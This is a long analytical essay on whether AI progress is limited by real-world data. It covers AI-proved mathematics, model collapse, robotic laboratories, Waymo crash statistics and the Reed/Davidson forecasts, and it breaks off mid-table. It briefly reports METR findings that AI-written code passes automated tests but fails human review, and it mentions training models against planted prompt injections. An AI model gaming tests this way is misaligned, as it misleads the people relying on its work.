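Two years later, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. An unreleased Claude model had found the proof with his guidance. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), the model's explanation of it runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician about seven years to read at 100 pages a day. But within two days, experts who had double-checked the Lean certificate were convinced that the proof was correct.

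This was the most famous of many results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

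The largest group of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on roughly one in eleven. Each result took on average about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing, the total per success was about eleven times higher. OpenAI could tolerate a failure rate of more than 90% because the attempts didn't have to wait for laboratories or patients.

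Some of the new results also build on others. One paper in the release proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and four others cite it. Another paper addresses whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, and its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release.

Errors can spread in the same way. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Mathematicians often have to correct new proofs, but a system that generates hundreds of results and immediately builds on them needs to catch errors quickly. A proof checker would reject a faulty step before anything could depend on it, but only 42% of the results came with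 a complete Lean certificate.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they meant. This is easy for the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's public library. Leech and colleagues therefore see little room for error or trickery. A conjecture that depends on dozens of new definitions would be harder to check.

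These results are the strongest evidence against the limiting argument as a general claim. The answers followed from axioms mathematicians already had, so finding them required the right chain of reasoning, not new observations of the world. But the models had centuries of human mathematics to learn from, and the results alone don't show how much of their skill came from that record and how much from practice with verifiers.

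They are weaker evidence about practical subjects. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas. None of this bears on Kelly's example of the ageing cell, because there are no axioms of ageing from which to derive a cure.

### Model collapse

Training on generated data can make a model worse if nothing checks the data. Suppose a program learns the mean and variance of people's heights from a sample of $n$ people. It then generates $n$ imaginary people, a second program learns from those, and so on. If each program estimates the variance in the simplest way, by averaging the squared distances from the sample mean, the expected variance after $t$ generations is

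$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 people per generation, the average variance in height falls to 37% of the original after 100 generations and below 1% after 500. Very tall and very short people vanish first, because a small sample often contains none, and the next program can't learn about people missing from its sample. A standard correction to the estimate keeps the average variance from falling, but in a typical run the variance still shrinks towards zero.

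In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that language models can degrade when trained on text from earlier models. They trained a small model on encyclopedia articles, trained the next on the first model's output, and continued for several generations. Given the start of a passage about medieval church towers, a late model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

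The main experiment discarded all the old data in each generation, which an AI company has no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues asked the same year what happens if generated data joins the old data instead of replacing it. For a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship, they could calculate the answer. If each generation replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error after $n$ generations is at most

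$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first model, which learned only from real data.

| Generations | Error if new data replaces old | Largest error if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Experiments with language models and image generators fitted this pattern. Keeping the real data therefore prevents runaway collapse, but the generated data in this calculation cannot bring the error below its starting point, because of the data processing inequality.

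Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues soon found, in theoretical work, that if even a small fixed share of a training set is synthetic and of lower quality than the rest, enlarging the set eventually stops reducing the error. An AI company that collects ten times as much web text may gain less than it expects if some of that text comes from older models and the company can't identify it.

Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in 2024 that using a verifier to select good synthetic examples, even imperfectly, can prevent the loss that training on synthetic data can cause. In late 2025 Bingji Yi and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that repeated training on verified data can improve the model at first, but eventually pulls it towards the verifier's standard, including any errors in that standard. A language model that learns from a slightly biased grader would first lose many of its own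 mistakes and then acquire the grader's, whereas a correct proof checker has no such mistakes to pass on.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming falls between mathematics and ordinary writing in how fully a computer can check the work. A program's tests run in seconds, so a model can practise on millions of tasks, but the tests cover only part of what people want from the program.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how often AI-written code passes automatic tests but is not good enough to use. In 2025 it tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that the researchers reviewed was ready to use without further work. In a larger METR study in 2026, four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed nearly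 300 AI-written changes to three well-known projects. They would have rejected about half of the changes that an automatic grader had passed. Some of the rejected changes broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the problem, and others were badly written. The maintainers also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and the estimate of about half is adjusted for this.

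The agents in the second study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure for current models is probably different, but the reason for the gap remains. If a project's tests don't check whether the next programmer will understand the code, a model trained only on test results gets no reward for making it understandable. Maintainers can judge that, but a careful review may take half an hour, compared with half a minute for the tests. A company could train another model to imitate the maintainers, but given Yi's result, its coding model would then drift towards the imitator's errors.

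The research group Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It points out that AI companies have targeted these subjects and that computers can easily check the answers, which makes both subjects suitable for training by trial and error. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

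### AI research

AI research is unusual because most of its target process runs inside the data centre. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher can train a small model with it and measure how well the model does, which is an intervention in the full sense. Step 2 of the limiting argument still holds, because nobody can be sure how a training method will behave without trying it. Step 3 is much weaker, because the AI company owns the process, can run many copies of it and doesn't need consent from patients.

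Experiments still take time and computing power. A small one may finish in an hour, but a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and a large model takes months to train however quickly the researchers think. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as other limits ease, and predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the main bottlenecks.

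OpenAI's agents already do a lot of this work. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

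A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents finished a research task without any help. The Rundown AI gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they gave agents, so part of the rise may come from better delegation. Success varied greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

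Open-ended research has no verifier like Lean. A computer can measure whether an idea lowered a model's error, but not whether it was the best idea to spend a month on. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, and very little of what the agents produced in September was high-level planning. When researchers sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra, released around the start of September, they credited people with those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

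### Where the recent gains came from

METR also looked at the models, because faster research doesn't necessarily make them better. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had access to internal data but did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

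On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that this may have come from reasoning training, which had helped OpenAI a year earlier, rather than from coding agents. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because the agents of the time were too weak.

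Both explanations involve improvement without much new data from the outside world. In METR's, AI speeds up AI research by helping to run experiments, which could raise the rate of progress again with each new generation. In nostalgebraist's, models learn from their own checked attempts, a new training method that might raise the rate once.

Another measure leaves out the reasoning stage altogether. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is

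$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that a model gives to each successive token $x_i$ of a text it has not seen. Lower is better. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, this depends only on the raw model and not on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

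OpenAI has published the pretraining loss for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Practice with verifiers can't explain this directly, because the measure excludes that stage of training. It could contribute indirectly if OpenAI used its reasoning models to write or filter text for pretraining. Otherwise the improvement has to come from more or better text, more computing power or better pretraining methods, and the published figures do not separate these.

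gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an ordinary cause. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and that model appeared just when the curve bends. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power that it had not been able to use well before. gw doesn't claim to be sure, but argues that any other explanation has to do better than this one. Codex's help with GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that AI also contributed something, though nobody has measured how much.

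The trend in broader measures of ability hasn't bent in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a tentative explanation from METR researchers, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing many tokens. Pretraining loss measures one prediction at a time, while most benchmarks let a model write out its reasoning and correct itself. A model could therefore improve a lot on pretraining loss without gaining as much on benchmarks.

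The sample of code is also a narrow test. A new model may predict OpenAI's code better partly because it was trained on more code of that kind. Somebody would have to try the model outside the data centre to find out how well it would help a nurse or an electrician.

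## The record in laboratories, on roads and at work

Outside the data centre, a system has to wait for yeast to grow, for powders to react in a furnace, or for a road crew to close a lane in front of it. Choosing experiments better can reduce the number it has to wait for, and robots can run more of them at once. One of the earliest projects measured these effects separately, but few others have.

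### A robot that chose its own experiments

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes the Robot Scientist, a machine that Ross King and colleagues built. It studied strains of yeast that each lacked one gene. Yeast makes certain amino acids in a series of chemical steps, each of which needs a particular enzyme. A strain that can't make one of these enzymes doesn't grow unless it gets a chemical from further along the series. The robot could identify which step the missing gene served by testing which chemicals restored growth.

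The robot had eight strains and nine chemicals, and could add one or two chemicals at a time. This gave 45 combinations for each strain, or 360 possible experiments. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot could run one experiment on each of four strains every 48 hours, so running all of them would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations showed that five well-chosen rounds, or about ten days, would be enough for most strains.

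King and colleagues compared three ways for a robot to choose experiments. The robot's own method picked the experiment that minimised the expected cost of reaching the answer. This cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. The method was also competitive with human performance.

The hundredfold saving overstates the benefit of choosing informative experiments, because part of it came from avoiding expensive chemicals. One of the nine chemicals cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, and a fifth of the possible experiments used it. Avoiding that chemical would have made the average random experiment about eight times cheaper. The threefold saving over the cheapest-first method is a better measure, because that method also avoided expensive chemicals.

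The test was also easier than new research, because biologists already knew what the eight genes do and the robot's model of the pathway included the correct hypotheses. Even so, for five of the genes, the robot could at best narrow the answer to between two and four enzymes. The laboratory lacked the chemicals needed to narrow it further, and no other experiments available to the robot could make up for that.

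### The A-Lab's disputed discoveries

Later robotic laboratories have run far more experiments. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes a system from 2021 that could make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. Even at that speed, a laboratory can't try everything. A recipe with ten settings, each with three possible values, has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ versions, and testing them all would take about 273 working days.

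The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders, which are used in batteries and ceramics. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab tried to make a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. For each compound, a program trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them, and measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. Other programs used the scattering pattern to estimate how much of the product was the target compound. If the target made up half the product or less, an active-learning program chose new ingredients and the robots tried again.

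In 17 days the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, each with four hours at full heat. By the corrected count, it made 36 of its 57 targets. Recipes modelled on published ones produced 30 of the 36, and active learning produced the other six. Active learning also improved the yield of three targets that the first recipes had already made.

The A-Lab's active-learning program used earlier results to avoid unnecessary experiments. Powders tend to react two at a time, so the lab kept a list of every pair that had reacted in its experiments. If a new recipe would lead to the same intermediate products as an old one, the program could predict the rest of the reaction and skip the test. In some cases this ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes.

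More computing would not have solved most of the failures. Of the 17 targets the A-Lab didn't make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. People obtained two more targets by regrinding some of the failed products by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Other failures came from errors in the original calculations. For example, the database listed one compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen as highly unstable, although chemists have often made it.

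The first version of the A-Lab paper reported 41 new compounds. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each result in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Many of the errors that Leeman and colleagues found concern disorder. In a crystal containing sodium and potassium, the two metals may alternate in a regular pattern or be scattered at random over the same positions. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets contains only regular patterns, because random ones are hard to calculate. It can therefore list a regular crystal as new when chemists have already made a random one from the same elements, and X-rays may not distinguish the two. Leeman and colleagues think that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known. They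 argue that anyone who claims a new material has to test whether known materials would explain the evidence equally well, and that automated analysis of X-ray patterns is not yet reliable enough for this.

In an *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 reported successes and marking the other four as inconclusive. They count a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, while Leeman and colleagues count the disordered version as a known material. Both groups can therefore be right, since the A-Lab made most of its targets but probably discovered few or no new materials.

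The A-Lab produced its results in 17 days, but the correction did not appear until 2026. By then the original claim had spread, and the 2026 review of robotic laboratories still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds. The underlying confusion has also continued. In *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) gives the example of MatterGen, a Microsoft program that predicted a new ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, whose atoms turned out to be disordered when researchers made it.

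An autonomous laboratory needs reliable checks even more than one that people direct. The A-Lab stopped working on a target as soon as its software classified the target as the main product, so a wrong classification also ended the attempts to make it.

### OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment, which OpenAI ran with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The researchers wanted a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells, by mixing the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA, amino acids and a source of energy. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to improve by intuition.

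OpenAI's GPT-5 designed plates of tiny test mixtures. Ginkgo's robots in Boston prepared the mixtures, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a glowing test protein each had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. In six months the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 a gram.

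People still did much of the work. They prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the robots' instructions. When GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures were giving different results, they changed some ingredients so that the robots could measure them more accurately. They also bought chemicals that GPT-5 suggested, improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and ran the final tests by hand in larger tubes.

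It is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices. The largest improvement came in the fourth of six rounds, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper with the best published recipe, and the robots began using the better extract and DNA at the same time. Smith and colleagues also did not compare GPT-5 with a simpler search program allowed the same number of tests, a comparison King and colleagues had made for the Robot Scientist.

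GPT-5 suggested several important ingredients of the best published recipe before it saw the paper, which is one sign of good judgement. But the large number of tests must also have helped. OpenAI estimates that such a laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

The reactions themselves took up a small part of the six months. If the robots had run all of each round's mixtures at once, six rounds of 20 hours would have taken five days. The rest went on preparing and running hundreds of plates, buying chemicals and improving the process. More robots could shorten much of that, so the project ran far slower than the biology allows.

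The robots' tests were also only a stand-in for the tubes in which people measured the final cost. Larger tubes let in more oxygen, which changes how well a mixture works:

| Mixture | Protein in a tube (grams per litre) | Protein in a robot's small well (grams per litre) | Cost per gram in a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published recipe | 2.39 | About 0.25 | $698 |
| GPT-5's cheapest | 3.04 | 0.29 | $422 |
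| GPT-5's best all-round mixture | 3.04 | 0.72 | $430 |
| A mixture that did well in small wells | 2.77 | 0.78 | $466 |

Of the six leading mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the one that was cheapest in tubes made the least protein in small wells. Measurements in the wells varied a lot, so this may be partly due to chance. But a search that relied entirely on wells could have rejected that mixture, and results in a factory's tanks may also differ from those in tubes. The results applied only partly to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues used one of the leading mixtures to make twelve other proteins, they detected nine, but only six in large enough amounts to see with a standard laboratory method.

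Unlike the virtual worlds in which ARIA tested Albert, these laboratories had bad measurements, missing ingredients and instruments that spilled or clogged. But they could repeat an experiment cheaply, and nobody was hurt when one failed. Driverless cars have neither advantage when they need to learn about serious crashes.

### Rare events on the road

Suppose crashes of some kind happen at a rate of $r$ per mile, independently of one another. The chance of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-rm}$. To be 95% confident that a car's rate is below $r$, its operator needs to drive far enough without a crash that this chance falls to 0.05. That takes

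$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

miles. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, estimates that human drivers on comparable streets in its cities have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Showing that a car does better would therefore take about 14 million miles without a single such crash. Deaths are rarer still. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so the same test for deaths would take about 240 million miles. Any crash along the way would raise the figure.

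Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The second figure is based on about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's, perhaps because the study counted different kinds of crashes.

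All this evidence is about past software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo keeps changing its cars and programs, so the current ones may behave differently from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Quartz (2026), so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that rate, testing one version of the software for deaths would take more than 14 months, during which Waymo could not change it.

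A larger fleet would shorten the wait, because a thousand cars can record rare events at the same time. But each extra car costs money and needs passengers and permission to drive.

Driving more miles of the same kind doesn't help with situations those miles leave out. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where the company began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. It changed the system and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

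On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo can return to California's freeways only once it shows regulators that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles on city streets did not prepare its cars for every closed freeway lane, which shows that a large amount of data can still leave gaps in coverage. Feedback can also be slow when a correction fails. Waymo thought its changes after May were good enough to resume service, but the incident near San Francisco came more than three months after the first rides resumed. For now, Waymo can collect freeway data only with specialists behind the wheel.

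### Is driving a fair comparison with chess?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, cite self-driving cars as a reason not to expect sudden progress in most practical subjects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into a product, getting people to adopt the product, and changing organisations and laws to suit it. They expect this process to be slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

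AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in a few hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars have also tried to improve their systems in repeated rounds, but have needed decades. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety and practical limits restrict how quickly the system can learn from each round. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes the same comparison, tracing Waymo's development back 20 years and noting that Waymo had to test each stage in careful field trials.

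AlphaZero and Waymo did learn under different conditions, but comparing a few hours with 20 years exaggerates the difference. AlphaZero's few hours cover only one training run, using a method that researchers had already developed. Waymo's 20 years include inventing sensors, maps and learning methods, and building a business. If AlphaZero's time were also counted from the first serious research in its field, it would include more than half a century of work on computer chess. Much of Waymo's history also predates today's AI, so the next physical task might take much less time.

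Tom Davidson uses driving to argue that progress could be faster. Transformer reports that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's cars needed. Since people can learn from so little data, a better learning method might let machines do so too. The teenager already has many years of experience of how objects and people move, but an AI system could also bring a lot of knowledge from other tasks.

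Learning to drive, however, is a different problem from proving that one drives safely. If a future system learned to drive perfectly in 20 hours, its maker would still need about 240 million miles to show from crash records alone that it caused fewer deaths than human drivers. The maker could use other evidence, such as near misses, simulations or how the system works, but regulators would have to accept it. Society lets teenagers drive after a short test partly because it has a century of records on how people like them go on to drive, and it has no such records for a new kind of driver.

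### Records of real work

Office work rarely involves anything as dangerous as a crash, but AI companies often can't see what happens in an office. Waymo owns its cars and keeps the data they record, whereas customers usually use a language model with documents and systems that the AI company doesn't own.

In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. He concludes that how fast people adopt AI limits how fast AI products can improve. The claim about the internet is too strong, since Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that better methods could still get several times as much out of the same text. But the internet contains few complete records of someone doing a job, including the false starts, the files they opened and the reasons for each decision.

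Customer use could fill this gap with especially useful data. When a model drafts a contract and a lawyer corrects it, the record contains the model's own mistake and a better answer. The passive Atari agents improved greatly once some of their data was of this kind. A company could also assign drafts to users at random, which would help it separate the effect of a draft from that of the lawyer who asked for it.

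Customers' records usually show whether somebody accepted an answer, not whether it was right. A lawyer might approve a clause that fails in court three years later, and nobody would send the result back to the AI company. Customers also tend to give a model the tasks they expect it to manage, so the records cover little of the rest of their work.

Many customers don't allow training on their records. A hospital's files describe its patients and a law firm's files contain its clients' secrets, so neither may be free to share them. A manufacturer might worry that its methods would end up in a model its competitors can buy. It would then bear the whole loss but receive only a small part of the benefit from a better model. The large AI companies generally promise business customers not to train on their data without permission, because many would otherwise not buy.

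A company can offer customers discounts in exchange for their data or train a private version of the model for each customer. Private versions protect secrets, but they also prevent what the model learns at one firm from improving its work at another. A system used in a thousand offices might then learn little more about work in general than one used in a single office.

AI companies therefore buy data or have it made. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing. They also use their own staff and computers to produce data. Some people guess that this work uses around 20% of the companies' computing, which would amount to billions of dollars more for each company.

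Part of the money pays for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. An accounting environment might contain invented invoices, a copy of accounting software and a program that grades the finished accounts. Suppose an expert who charges $150 an hour needs ten hours to write and check one task. A thousand tasks would then cost $1.5 million, and a thousand tasks for each of 500 occupations would cost $750 million. These figures are illustrative, but a large AI company could probably afford such a collection if it could find the experts.

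The experts who write training tasks may be harder to find than to pay. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden instructions that attackers plant in documents or web pages. The people who write these tasks must be very good at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that there is a limited number of them to hire. He warned that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

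AI could write more of the tasks itself. But Transformer describes sceptics who say that current models don't understand messy workplaces well enough to imitate them, and won't until they have data from real ones. Their view is probably too pessimistic for tasks whose results a program can check, such as balancing accounts. It is more convincing for tasks like calming an angry customer, where a simulated customer may react in ways no real one would.

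Recording experts at work would avoid invented details. Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. A video of an engineer staring at a faulty machine for ten minutes shows almost nothing of what the engineer was thinking. Asking the engineer to explain each step would help, but it would slow the work and still miss skills that people use but can't describe.

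### How the fields compare

A car passes a closed lane in seconds, and a model can write a contract in a minute, but the developer may wait years for enough crashes or court rulings to judge the result. The table therefore gives both the usual length of one experiment and any longer wait for the outcome needed to judge it. The times are rough. A "good" simulator is one that a developer could rely on without much further testing in the real process.

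| Field | Length of one experiment | Is there a good simulator? | Who controls access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Less than a second to a few minutes | Yes, the rules are exact | The developer |
| Formal mathematics | Seconds to hours | None needed; a proof checker verifies the answer | The developer |
| Software | Seconds to hours for tests; months to find out whether the code is easy to maintain | Often, since a copy of the program can run in isolation | The developer, or the customer who owns the code |
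| AI research | An hour for a small model; months for a large one | Partly; small models may mislead about large ones | The AI company |
| Cell-free protein production | About a day | No | The laboratory and its suppliers |
| Yeast genetics | About two days | Only for pathways that biologists already understand well | The laboratory |
| Inorganic materials | Hours to days; longer to identify the product with certainty | Partly; calculations handle disordered crystals badly | The laboratory |
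| Driving | Seconds for one manoeuvre; a year or more of fleet driving to compare death rates | Partly; rare situations and human reactions are hard to imitate | Regulators and the fleet's owner |
| Office work | Minutes to weeks; sometimes years to learn the outcome | For some tasks that a program can check | Employers and their clients |
| New drugs | Weeks to years for a trial | No, although models help to choose candidates | Patients, ethics committees and regulators |
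| School curricula | A term to several years | No | Schools, parents and governments |
| Monetary policy | A year or more to see most of the effect | No; economic models disagree | The central bank |
| Slowing human ageing | Years to decades | No | Volunteers, ethics committees and regulators |

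## Forecasts: would the need for data slow an intelligence explosion?

An AI company can run most of its AI research inside its own data centres, but it can't do the same for medicine, law or manufacturing. Forecasters disagree about how quickly a system that had become superhuman at AI research would master everything else. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought have argued the two sides in most detail. Both expect AI to change the world enormously, but Davidson guesses that it would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, while Reed expects slow progress through one field after another. The publication Transformer summarises the sceptics' estimates as maybe five years, maybe 20, maybe longer.

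### Reed: no skill without practice

Reed's May 2026 essay *The Goodhart Singularity* starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Reed's evidence is that AI abilities have been uneven. For example, models could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. One engineer there spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single failure in a leading model. If practice on some tasks produced skill at all of them, AI companies would not need to buy fixes one at a time.

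This is evidence about how companies were training models in early 2026, although part of it comes from a firm that sells the fixes. Practice in one subject does sometimes improve performance in another. The models in *Absolute Zero* practised only programming, and two of them gained more than ten points in mathematics.

Reed argues that AI lacks material to practise on for most kinds of work, because the internet holds plenty of advice about tasks but few records of anyone carrying them out. Claude, for example, can write well about strategy in the card game Dominion but plays it poorly. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because the code that people leave online is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, bringing AI to today's level at programming would take tens of billions of hours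 of human labour. Reed thinks most other fields are now where programming would be without the internet, but admits that this premise is partly a guess.

The usual reply is that future AI will need much less data. Reed answers that better sample efficiency can't help where there is no relevant data. That is true, but there is usually some. A system that has never seen a particular company negotiate has still read about thousands of other negotiations, and an afternoon of listening would give it some direct data too. Reed's point is strongest for facts that nobody has recorded, such as which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine's army most, and weaker for skills that resemble ones the system already has.

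Reed then gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. One is that a system can't tell whether it is improving at a task without a reliable way to check the results. As evidence, Reed cites METR's finding that much AI-written code passes automatic tests but not human review. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that used its own test to practise running restaurants might only get better at the test.

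The other reason, which Reed calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Sales figures for a new product reflect what many people know and want, but they don't exist until people decide whether to buy, so a simulator would have nothing to copy. Reed compares this to planning for the board game Twilight Imperium, where Reed prepares for weeks and the other players usually wreck the plan within five minutes.

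The example of the toy firm supports part of this. The firm could not learn from its archive how shops would react to a published forecast, but in the simplest case it could find out from two rounds of forecasts. Hayek's point shows that some contact with a market is necessary, but not that a lot is.

Reed also considers a system that leaves the data centre knowing little about most jobs but able to learn them very quickly. Reed doubts that AI researchers could create such a system there, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Davidson rejects this step, and neither can yet point to a direct test.

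Reed told Transformer that a lack of data would also slow AI research. Running a huge computing cluster or judging which idea deserves a month's work takes experience that people rarely write down. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed suspects that an AI company would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that such problems would add several years. Reed offers no calculation for this estimate, which is a judgement about how difficult projects tend to go.

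### Davidson: slower, but still accelerating

In a September 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson divides the future into three phases and considers whether data quantity, quality or coverage would fall short in each.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level at AI research | Shortages already reduce the gains from larger training runs | Shortages already reduce the gains from larger training runs | Could cause a long delay if skills generalise poorly |
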